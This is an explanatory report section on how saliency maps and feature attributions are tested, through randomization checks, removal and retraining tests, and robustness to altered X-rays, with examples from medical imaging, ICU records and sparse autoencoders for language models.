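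In the label check, the tester shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorizing them, so on new images it did no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as the original network, the maps could not have been explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The label check takes more computation than the weight check because it requires training a second network, and the X-ray studies described below used only the weight check.

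These experiments include three methods that this report has not yet described. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. SmoothGrad adds noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

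The tester also needs a number for how similar two maps are. The usual choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to compare images. It takes a small patch A from one map and the patch B at the same place in the other, and computes

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all patches. If the two patches have the same mean and the same variance, SSIM is almost exactly their correlation. With variances of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.02, for instance, it is about 0.5. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score about 0.

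### Which methods failed in 2018

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, then compared its guided backpropagation map with one from the same network with random weights. They found the two maps "virtually indistinguishable".

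Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible in the map after several blocks of the network were randomized. A rank correlation that ignored signs also stayed high, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a bright object on a dark background, which is common in X-rays, keeps its outline even when the gradients are random.

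Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and found that its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A network with one layer shows how this can happen. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it gave a positive result. In an area of even brightness, either all nine results are positive or none are, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some are positive and some are not, so the gradient changes. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter's weights are random.

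In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues judged the methods partly by looking at the maps, and they set no numerical threshold for passing. They passed Grad-CAM but failed guided backpropagation, even though both methods' maps of photographs stayed about equally similar to the originals under randomization, as measured by SSIM.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, did set one in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). The journal version is titled *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). The study used two public collections of chest X-rays, with 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 for pneumonia. Doctors had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around each pneumonia.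 Arun and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks, which had AUCs of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

The eight methods included XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. For each method, Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair showing two different films, and set the threshold at their average SSIM. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and its map from a fully random network was below that threshold. They reasoned that losing everything the network had learned should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient.

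| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| Smooth integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
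| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018, passed on both. On pneumothorax it passed by only 0.004, while its scores had a standard deviation of 0.076, and it passed only once the last layer was random. Arun and colleagues treat this as a sign of limited sensitivity. The gradient failed by 0.011 and Grad-CAM passed by 0.005, so a different sample of 50 pairs could have reversed any of these three results. XRAI's failure on pneumothorax is much clearer.

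The threshold for passing varies a lot between methods. On pneumothorax, guided Grad-CAM passed with an SSIM of 0.409 while the gradient failed with 0.250. Guided Grad-CAM has a higher threshold because its maps of different patients already resemble one another. Setting the threshold this way is a sensible way to give SSIM a scale, but it makes the check easier to pass for methods that produce much the same map for every patient.

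The study also measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in the training and validation films into a single mask and used it as the map for every new patient. This average mask depends on neither the network nor the patient's film. It scored 0.142 on pneumothorax, significantly better than four of the eight methods and not significantly different from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. On pneumonia it scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight. Only XRAI did better on both, with 0.224 and 0.519. A network trained specifically to find the abnormality scored 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network when a hospital wants to know where the abnormality is.

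XRAI thus localized best and failed the weight check on both datasets. Both results are possible because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest, as the average mask shows, so a map can overlap the doctors' boxes without using much of what the network learned. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients overlapped the boxes better when the network was random than when it was trained, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference.

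A faithful map can also score low, as with the side markers on the COVID-19 films. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a tube is a good clue that the patient has the condition. If a model relies on that clue, a faithful map will highlight the tube, but much of the tube can lie outside the outline.

Two further tests compared trained networks with one another. To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained a second Inception v3 on the same films and compared its maps with the first one's. To test reproducibility, they compared the maps with those from a network of another design, DenseNet-121. They set a lower threshold at an SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, and a higher one at the agreement between two networks trained to find the abnormality. On pneumothorax, the higher threshold was 0.976, and repeatability ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI.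 On pneumonia, XRAI's repeatability of 0.836 exceeded the higher threshold of 0.802, the only case in which a saliency method did so. XRAI was also the most reproducible method on both datasets, scoring 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia.

These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. Two networks with equally good AUCs may rely on different parts of a film, in which case faithful maps should differ. A method can also achieve high repeatability by ignoring the network. For example, the average mask would have perfect repeatability and reproducibility but would fail the weight check completely. XRAI's results partly follow this pattern, and Arun and colleagues suggest that its maps are stable because it combines pixels into regions.

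### The same check on arm X-rays

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) applied the same four criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Three radiologists boxed the abnormalities, and their agreement with one another served as the standard. None of the six methods met all four criteria. Localization ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, compared with 0.816 for the average radiologist. Repeatability, this time measured as intersection over union, ranged from 0.427 to 0.551, with the best method not far behind the radiologists' 0.613.

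Five methods passed the weight check: Grad-CAM, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI. Two of these, integrated gradients and XRAI, had failed on both chest datasets. An earlier conference abstract from the same group, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), tested the same six methods on the same collection of 40,561 films and reported three passes, for the gradient, integrated gradients and smooth integrated gradients. Four of the six results therefore differed between the two reports, with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and XRAI going from fail to pass and smooth integrated gradients going from pass to fail. Because results changed this much within one research group, a single pass in a paper about a clinical model is weak support for that model's heat maps.

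Clinical papers do cite passed randomization checks. *LAYER* (2025), a study of which tissue layers contribute to a model's detection of myofascial low back pain, replaced the model's weights with random ones and found that the average size of the importance scores dropped significantly. It took this as confirmation that the scores came from what the model had learned. But smaller random weights can shrink every score without changing the pattern, so a drop in size doesn't rule out a method that is insensitive to what the model learned. Comparing the ranking of the tissue layers before and after randomization would have been more informative.

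### When the task causes the fail

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the 2018 failures came from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should rely on it, and a random network will probably respond to it as well. The two maps then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly. Everyday photographs with one centered object may have the same problem.

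They built tasks in which the right map for the trained network had to differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the espresso's label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures, although the trained network was only 77% accurate.

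Yona and Greenfeld showed that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but they did so by displaying example maps on simple artificial tasks, which gives little reason to trust the method on an X-ray. Their objection to randomization checks still applies in medicine. An enlarged heart is a large object with a clear border in roughly the same place on every X-ray, and a random network could easily respond to it. Failing the check on that diagnosis would therefore be weaker evidence against an explanation method than failing it on small nodules that can appear anywhere in the lung.

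### Noise that passes and faithful maps that don't

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised another objection, a mathematical one, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The second factor of the SSIM formula contains the covariance between the two maps. If the maps don't correlate negatively on average, the lowest expected SSIM, and so the best result in the check, comes from a map whose pixels have zero covariance with the other map's, as random noise does. The second factor then shrinks to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero for any map with visible contrast. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect measured this in 2018, when they compared gradient maps with pure noise to calibrate SSIM and got an average SSIM of 0.00027.

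A method that returned new random noise for every image would therefore score better than every real method. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so the gradient's good results in the weight check may come partly from its sensitivity to the network and partly from its noisiness, and SSIM cannot separate the two.

Other measures err in the opposite direction and make unrelated maps look similar. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, compared maps before and after full randomization by cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The built-in map of the study's own model kept a cosine of 0.963, which looks like a clear fail. It looks like a clear pass when judged by the patches ranked in the top 10% before and after, which overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10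 expected by chance. The cosine is high because the maps are smooth and have no negative scores. Even two unrelated maps have a cosine of 1/1.04, or about 0.96, if their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should partly survive when the tester randomizes a network from the output down. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers, which are still intact, and g for the upper layers, now random. They gave three reasons:

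- If φ ignores some part of the image, such as an even stretch of background, then g(φ(x)) ignores it too, whatever g is. A faithful map gives that part a low score both before and after.
- Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 possible classes still correlated strongly with the original outputs. The network was still doing much the same thing, so its explanation ought to have been much the same.
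- Strong signals from the lower layers tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. If one group of signals is ten times as strong as another group of equal size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron's positive output is at most about 3%.

These arguments concern partial randomization, and they don't justify a map that doesn't change at all. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports such a case for SplitLRP, a new method that passes relevance backwards through a network. After the last three layers were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00. The paper cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the check as a complementary diagnostic. But those last layers determine which class the network predicts, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized can hardly explain why the network predicted one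 diagnosis over another.

Binder and colleagues agree with the principle behind the check, that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They object to ranking methods by how far SSIM falls, and recommend using the check only to see whether randomization has any effect. They began their analysis because these rankings conflicted with those from removal tests (covered in the next section), where guided backpropagation did better than the gradient.

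### Two repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the test to try to fix these problems. Neither randomizes the model from the output down.

The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), makes 50 copies of the image with slight random changes, makes a map for each, and averages the maps before comparing networks. Averaging cancels most of the noise. The test also randomizes the network's layers starting from the input, so that no trained lower layers remain to pass on their patterns. As the theorem predicts, the SSIM scores of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose (a worse result), while those of guided backpropagation barely moved. The largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for a small part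 of the differences.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, measures the entropy of each map instead of comparing maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The final score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. For example, suppose the trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, and the random network's map has half in each. The entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693, an increase of 113%. A map of pure noise has the same entropy before and after randomization, so it scores about zero, which is correct because noise doesn't depend on the model.

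Under this version of the check, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of their order in 2018. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and all the images were photographs, digits or clothing. Meaningless random maps ranked lower than under the original check, but in some settings they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, so the test isn't ready for choosing between methods for a hospital.

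Hedström and colleagues also scored the checks for reliability, on a scale where 1 means that a check is unaffected by trivial disturbances and responds properly to serious ones. The original MPRT scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. All ten explanation methods changed to some degree when the whole network was random, so all ten pass the check when it is used as Binder and colleagues recommend.

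### Random controls for language models

Researchers have also applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a tool for explaining language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the activity inside a language model as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers have another language model read the passages that activate a feature and write a description of it, such as "mentions of fever". They score the description by how well a model using it can recognize where the feature is active.

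Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for language models of up to 6.9 billion weights and for copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. But features from the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. A description like "the word fever" can be accurate for a feature in a random network, because a network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word.

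Some scores distinguish trained models from random ones better than others. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained model of about a billion weights with the same model before training, when its weights were random. The trained model did significantly better on most tests that use known concepts, but only slightly better on the automatic descriptions, and the random model did better on one test.

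Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead froze part of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing a feature changes the language model's output as intended, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. None of these studies used medical models, but a company that offered such feature descriptions as explanations of a clinical language model would need to report how much better they score than a random control.

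### How much a fail or a pass proves

A failed randomization check is most informative when the whole network is random, the comparison keeps plus and minus signs, more than one similarity measure agrees, and a trained and an untrained network should rely on different things for the task. A method that fails under those conditions can't show what a network has learned. For example, the side marker on a film is a bright letter with sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it whether or not the network used it. For the COVID-19 classifier of DeGrave and colleagues, such a map would have pointed to the right fault by accident, and it would suggest the same fault in a sound model. A failure under weaker conditions, such as the gradient missing the pneumothorax threshold by 0.011, justifies little more than repeating the test.

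Passing both checks shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the dependence is useful. A program that used the weights only as the starting number for a random-number generator would give a different map for every network. It would pass both checks, even though its maps would contain no information about what any network does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and Yona and Greenfeld add that the condition may be too weak to separate the methods people use in practice.

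The blood-pressure model from the previous section has the same difficulty without any noise. Its gradient is its two weights, and the weight for age is about as large as the weight for blood pressure. Randomizing the weights changes both numbers, and training on shuffled diagnoses brings both close to zero, so the gradient passes both checks. Pattern, which gives age a score of zero, also passes both. The two methods disagree about whether age matters, and no randomization check can determine which one a doctor should read.

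## Removal tests: does the prediction change when important inputs are taken away?

A removal test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour, whereas a randomization check compares one explanation with another. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. If an explanation attributes a patient's high predicted risk of death to lactate and heart rate, removing those two values should lower it. The tester needs to be able to run the model but doesn't need a reference explanation. However, most models require a number for every input, so the tester has to replace each removed value with another one.

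### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned the idea into two scores for image classifiers. For *deletion*, the tester removes pixels in order, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For *insertion*, the tester starts with an image stripped of detail and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

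The same calculation works for a table of measurements. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 80% from four values. Removing them in the order one explanation gives lowers the risk to 40%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which gives an area of 0.35. Removing them in the reverse order gives 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and an area of 0.65. The first ranking is better by this measure.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on human judgement, because a map can correctly show what a classifier relies on and still miss the region a person has marked, as with the side markers on the COVID-19 films.

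But their scores depend on the filling as well as the map. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because the classifier might classify an oval patch restored to a plain grey canvas as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring small patches hardly affected the prediction. A good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. The two scores can disagree about which explanation method is best. *TimeREISE* (2022), which replaced points in time series with mean values, found that the results for insertion were the opposite of those for deletion. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found similar reversals in images when they removed the least important pixels first rather than the most important.

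### Taking measurements out of intensive-care records

In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used removal tests on hospital data because they had no reference explanation for it. They took 22,988 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV records. A recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in sequence, received 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory values for each hour of a 48-hour stay, along with fixed facts such as age. It predicted death within the next 48 hours with an AUC of 0.794.

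The paper's own explanation method, FIT, scores each measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for:

score = KL(p_all ‖ p_before) − KL(p_all ‖ p_one)

Here p_before is the prediction before the new hour's data arrive, p_all is the prediction with all of the new data, and p_one is the prediction with only the measurement being scored. For p_one, a second network fills in plausible values for the other new measurements. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they differ. Suppose the new data raise the risk from 20% to 60%, and lactate alone would have raised it to 50%. Lactate scores 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. A measurement that would have left the risk at 20% scores zero.

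Tonekaboni and colleagues removed a value by replacing it with the same patient's previous one. They ran two versions of the test. One removed every value that scored above the 95th percentile for the explanation method being tested. The other removed the 50 highest-scoring of each patient's roughly 1,300 values, and used only patients whose predicted risk had changed a great deal. They repeated both on a second network, which predicted whether a patient would need treatments such as ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. The table gives the drop in AUC, where a larger drop is taken to mean a better explanation.

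| Method | Death, top 5% removed | Death, 50 values removed | Treatment, top 5% removed | Treatment, 50 values removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
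| Augmented occlusion | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| RETAIN | 0.020 | 0.032 | – | – |

DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference input backwards through the network. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients. Occlusion replaces a value with a random number and records the change in output, while augmented occlusion draws the replacement from the recorded data instead. RETAIN is a network with built-in importance weights.

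FIT came first on the mortality model, although its lead over DeepLIFT in the 5% test was 0.001, well within the margin of error. On the treatment model, it came sixth of seven when 50 values were removed. These results don't show that one method is best for intensive-care data in general. The comparison also didn't include a random ranking, so it is unclear how much the AUC would have fallen if 50 values had been replaced at random.

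### When two inputs give the same warning

Creatinine and urea both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either is high, and a patient has high levels of both. Replacing only one of them with a normal value doesn't change the prediction, because the other still triggers the alarm, but replacing both turns the alarm off.

If the tester removes one input at a time, each has an effect of zero. If the tester starts from a patient with two normal values and inserts one high value, each has an effect of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added gets all the credit and the second gets none, so each gets an average of one half. All three results describe the same simple model correctly, and they differ because each method measures something different about it.

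Removing inputs cumulatively helps, but only for deletion. If the model also receives sodium but ignores it, the ranking creatinine, urea, sodium has a deletion area of 0.50, and the ranking creatinine, sodium, urea has a worse one of 0.83. Both rankings have an insertion area of 0.83, because the alarm sounds as soon as creatinine is restored. Insertion therefore cannot show that the second ranking puts sodium ahead of urea, which could raise the alarm by itself.

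Intensive-care records contain a lot of this redundancy. Tonekaboni and colleagues' network received systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, though any two of these roughly determine the third. It also received the prothrombin time, a measure of clotting, and the INR, which laboratories calculate from it. Values also repeated over time because the team had filled the hours between blood tests with the last result. If potassium was measured at 6:00, replacing only that entry might leave copies at 7:00 and 8:00.

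Results on one of the team's artificial datasets suggest how redundancy can distort a comparison. Each series had three inputs with occasional spikes, and the correct output switched from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of those inputs, so the right explanation was that spike. Augmented occlusion matched this known answer best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.932, followed by ordinary occlusion at 0.894. Integrated gradients came fourth at 0.671. But in the removal test, integrated gradients had the largest drop in AUC, 0.375, compared with 0.344 for augmented occlusion and 0.231 for ordinary occlusion.

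Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the gradient methods marked every spike in the relevant input, while the occlusion methods marked only the first. This probably explains part of the reversal. If the tester removes only the first spike, a later one can still switch the output, as the urea did for the alarm. If a method wrongly marks every spike, the tester removes the later ones too, and the method scores better. However, the drops for integrated gradients varied widely between runs, and augmented occlusion came first again when the team measured the drop in accuracy instead of AUC. On the team's two more complex artificial datasets, FIT did best both against the known answers and on the removal test.

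### Replacement values that no patient would have

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls from 110/70 to 65/40 within an hour, and an explanation ranks the new diastolic value, 40, as important. Replacing that value with the previous one, 70, gives a reading of 65/70, in which the diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic. No patient has such a reading, and the network was not trained to handle one. The prediction might change because the network relied on the diastolic pressure, or because it responds erratically to an impossible record.

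Leaving a laboratory value blank can also distort the test, because whether a hospital patient has a result is itself informative. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect that a patient is in shock. If the model has learned to treat a missing lactate as a sign that no one was worried, deleting a high result replaces evidence of illness with reassurance. Filling in the average implies that someone ordered the test and found nothing remarkable, and carrying the last value forward implies that the patient is stable. All three methods therefore replace the lactate result with other information instead of just removing it.

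Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information the task required, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images looked unfamiliar. If an explanation had chosen which pixels to remove, a removal test on the original network would have counted much of that drop in the explanation's favour.

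### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built a test on this finding, *remove and retrain* (ROAR). It has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better explanation.

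The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with a random ranking and an edge detector. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three large photo datasets. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. One squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

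Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the explanation described. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, the inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have supplied the same information. For example, a new model trained without creatinine would learn to rely more on urea.

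ROAR's retraining step matters most when looking for spurious signals. Suppose a COVID-19 classifier relies on the side markers on chest X-rays, and its heat map correctly highlights them. ROAR would erase the markers from all the X-rays and train a new network. The positive and negative X-rays also differed in other ways, so the new network could probably still tell them apart. Accuracy would hardly fall, and the heat map would get a poor score even though it was faithful. Swapping the markers and running the original network, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the classifier relies on them.

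A retrained network can also learn from where pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester blanks it out, but the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, and the good explanation fails the test. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, which makes the gaps' outlines hard to detect. Because ROAD doesn't retrain the network, it takes up to 99% less computing time.

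Both tests are also biased towards blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without reference to the network. Retrained accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed a single random rectangle of the same area. A large block can hide the whole bird, whereas scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels.

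Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The two SmoothGrad variants may have done well partly for the same reason, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

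Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) later applied ROAR to hospital data in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. The networks they tested predicted death in hospital from 164 inputs, using 43,005 intensive-care stays. They chose ROAR because the true importance of the inputs was unknown. ArchDetect, a method designed to find interactions between inputs, scored best on every network, and they then used its scores to examine whether the networks relied on demographic features such as ethnicity. A good ROAR score is evidence that ArchDetect finds inputs that help to predict death in these records, but it is weaker evidence that a particular network used a patient's ethnicity, which is what an auditor would want to know.

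### Explanation methods built on the same step

Many explanation methods compute their scores by removing or altering inputs, so they may score well on a removal test because they resemble it. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion scores along with RISE, an explanation method that covers random parts of an image thousands of times. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that RISE's importance score for a pixel is essentially the average output over the versions in which that pixel is visible. FIT also compares predictions with and without certain measurements.

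In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) state the objection mathematically. A common kind of test alters the patient's inputs slightly, uses the importance scores to predict the model's new output and measures the error. LIME finds its scores by minimizing this kind of error. If the test alters the inputs in the same way as LIME and uses the same measure of error, no linear explanation can beat LIME. SHAP wins with a different choice of alterations, and the gradient wins with very small ones, so the tester's choice can decide the winner in advance.

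Removal-based explanation methods seldom remove inputs in exactly the same way as the test. For example, RISE covers random regions, while the deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, so RISE could still have scored worse than other methods. When a removal-based method does score better, the result is more convincing if the test replaces removed inputs in a different way from the method.

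### Removal scores against known answers

Removal tests used in place of a reference explanation should agree with one where it exists. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this on artificial time series in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 time points of random noise, with a level shift, pulse, wave or trend added at a random place. The two classes differed only in the strength of this pattern or only in its length, which made eight datasets. The researchers trained two neural network designs on each dataset and explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

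They scored every explanation twice. The known-answer score was the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the pattern, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect explanation gives 1. The removal score replaced time points with zeros or with noise, once from the most important down and once from the least important up:

removal score = average over steps of (confidence after removing the least important − confidence after removing the most important)

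It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the points ranked as important mattered more to the prediction.

The two scores often disagreed about which class had better explanations. Explanations scored better against the known answers for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but scored better on removal for the other class in six. For one network and waves of different strengths, occlusion found the strong waves much better than the weak ones (0.68 against 0.31), but its removal score when inputs were replaced with zeros was lower for the strong waves (0.23 against 0.56). Within each class of each dataset, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

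One possible cause is that a network with two classes must assign even an empty series to one of them. Removing data from a series that the network already assigns to that class can hardly lower its confidence. An intensive-care model that gives a low risk to a record full of average values would have the same problem with healthy patients. Removing their normal results would not change the prediction, however faithful the explanation was.

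The disagreement doesn't prove that the removal scores were wrong about the networks. The known answer was the whole stretch of time that contained the pattern, but a network can detect a level shift from its edge alone. An explanation that marked only the edge would be faithful to such a network but score poorly against the known answer. Baer and colleagues raise this point. They also used only simple series with a single variable. Still, their results show that a good removal score is poor evidence that an explanation has found the part of the data that separates the classes, although researchers often read it that way.

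### Changing the film without changing the map

A removal test takes away the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) instead altered chest X-rays very slightly and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change in its saliency map. If the map explains the prediction, the two should change together.

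One study tested seven saliency methods on its own networks, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images, and also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. It reported the results as correlations between changes in the prediction and changes in the saliency map. On the chest X-rays, the highest correlation for any method was 0.25 in the sensitivity test, which checks whether the map changes when the prediction changes, and 0.12 in the robustness test, which checks whether the map stays the same when the prediction does.

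The researchers had no access to the internal details of the commercial prototype's network, but they still altered the films so that its AUC fell by 8.6% while its saliency map stayed the same. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of films and identified the altered ones less than 44.8% of the time. A doctor using the prototype could therefore have received worse predictions with the same reassuring map, and would probably not have noticed anything odd about the film.

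Zhang and colleagues searched for alterations that would change the prediction but not the map, so their result shows that such films can exist but doesn't measure how often they occur in a clinic. An unchanged map may still be right about location. If the alteration changed the texture of a patch of lung that the network was already using, the same patch would matter before and after. But the map would not show what changed the prediction, and neither would any other explanation that only marks locations.

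### AXE: predicting the output from the top-ranked inputs

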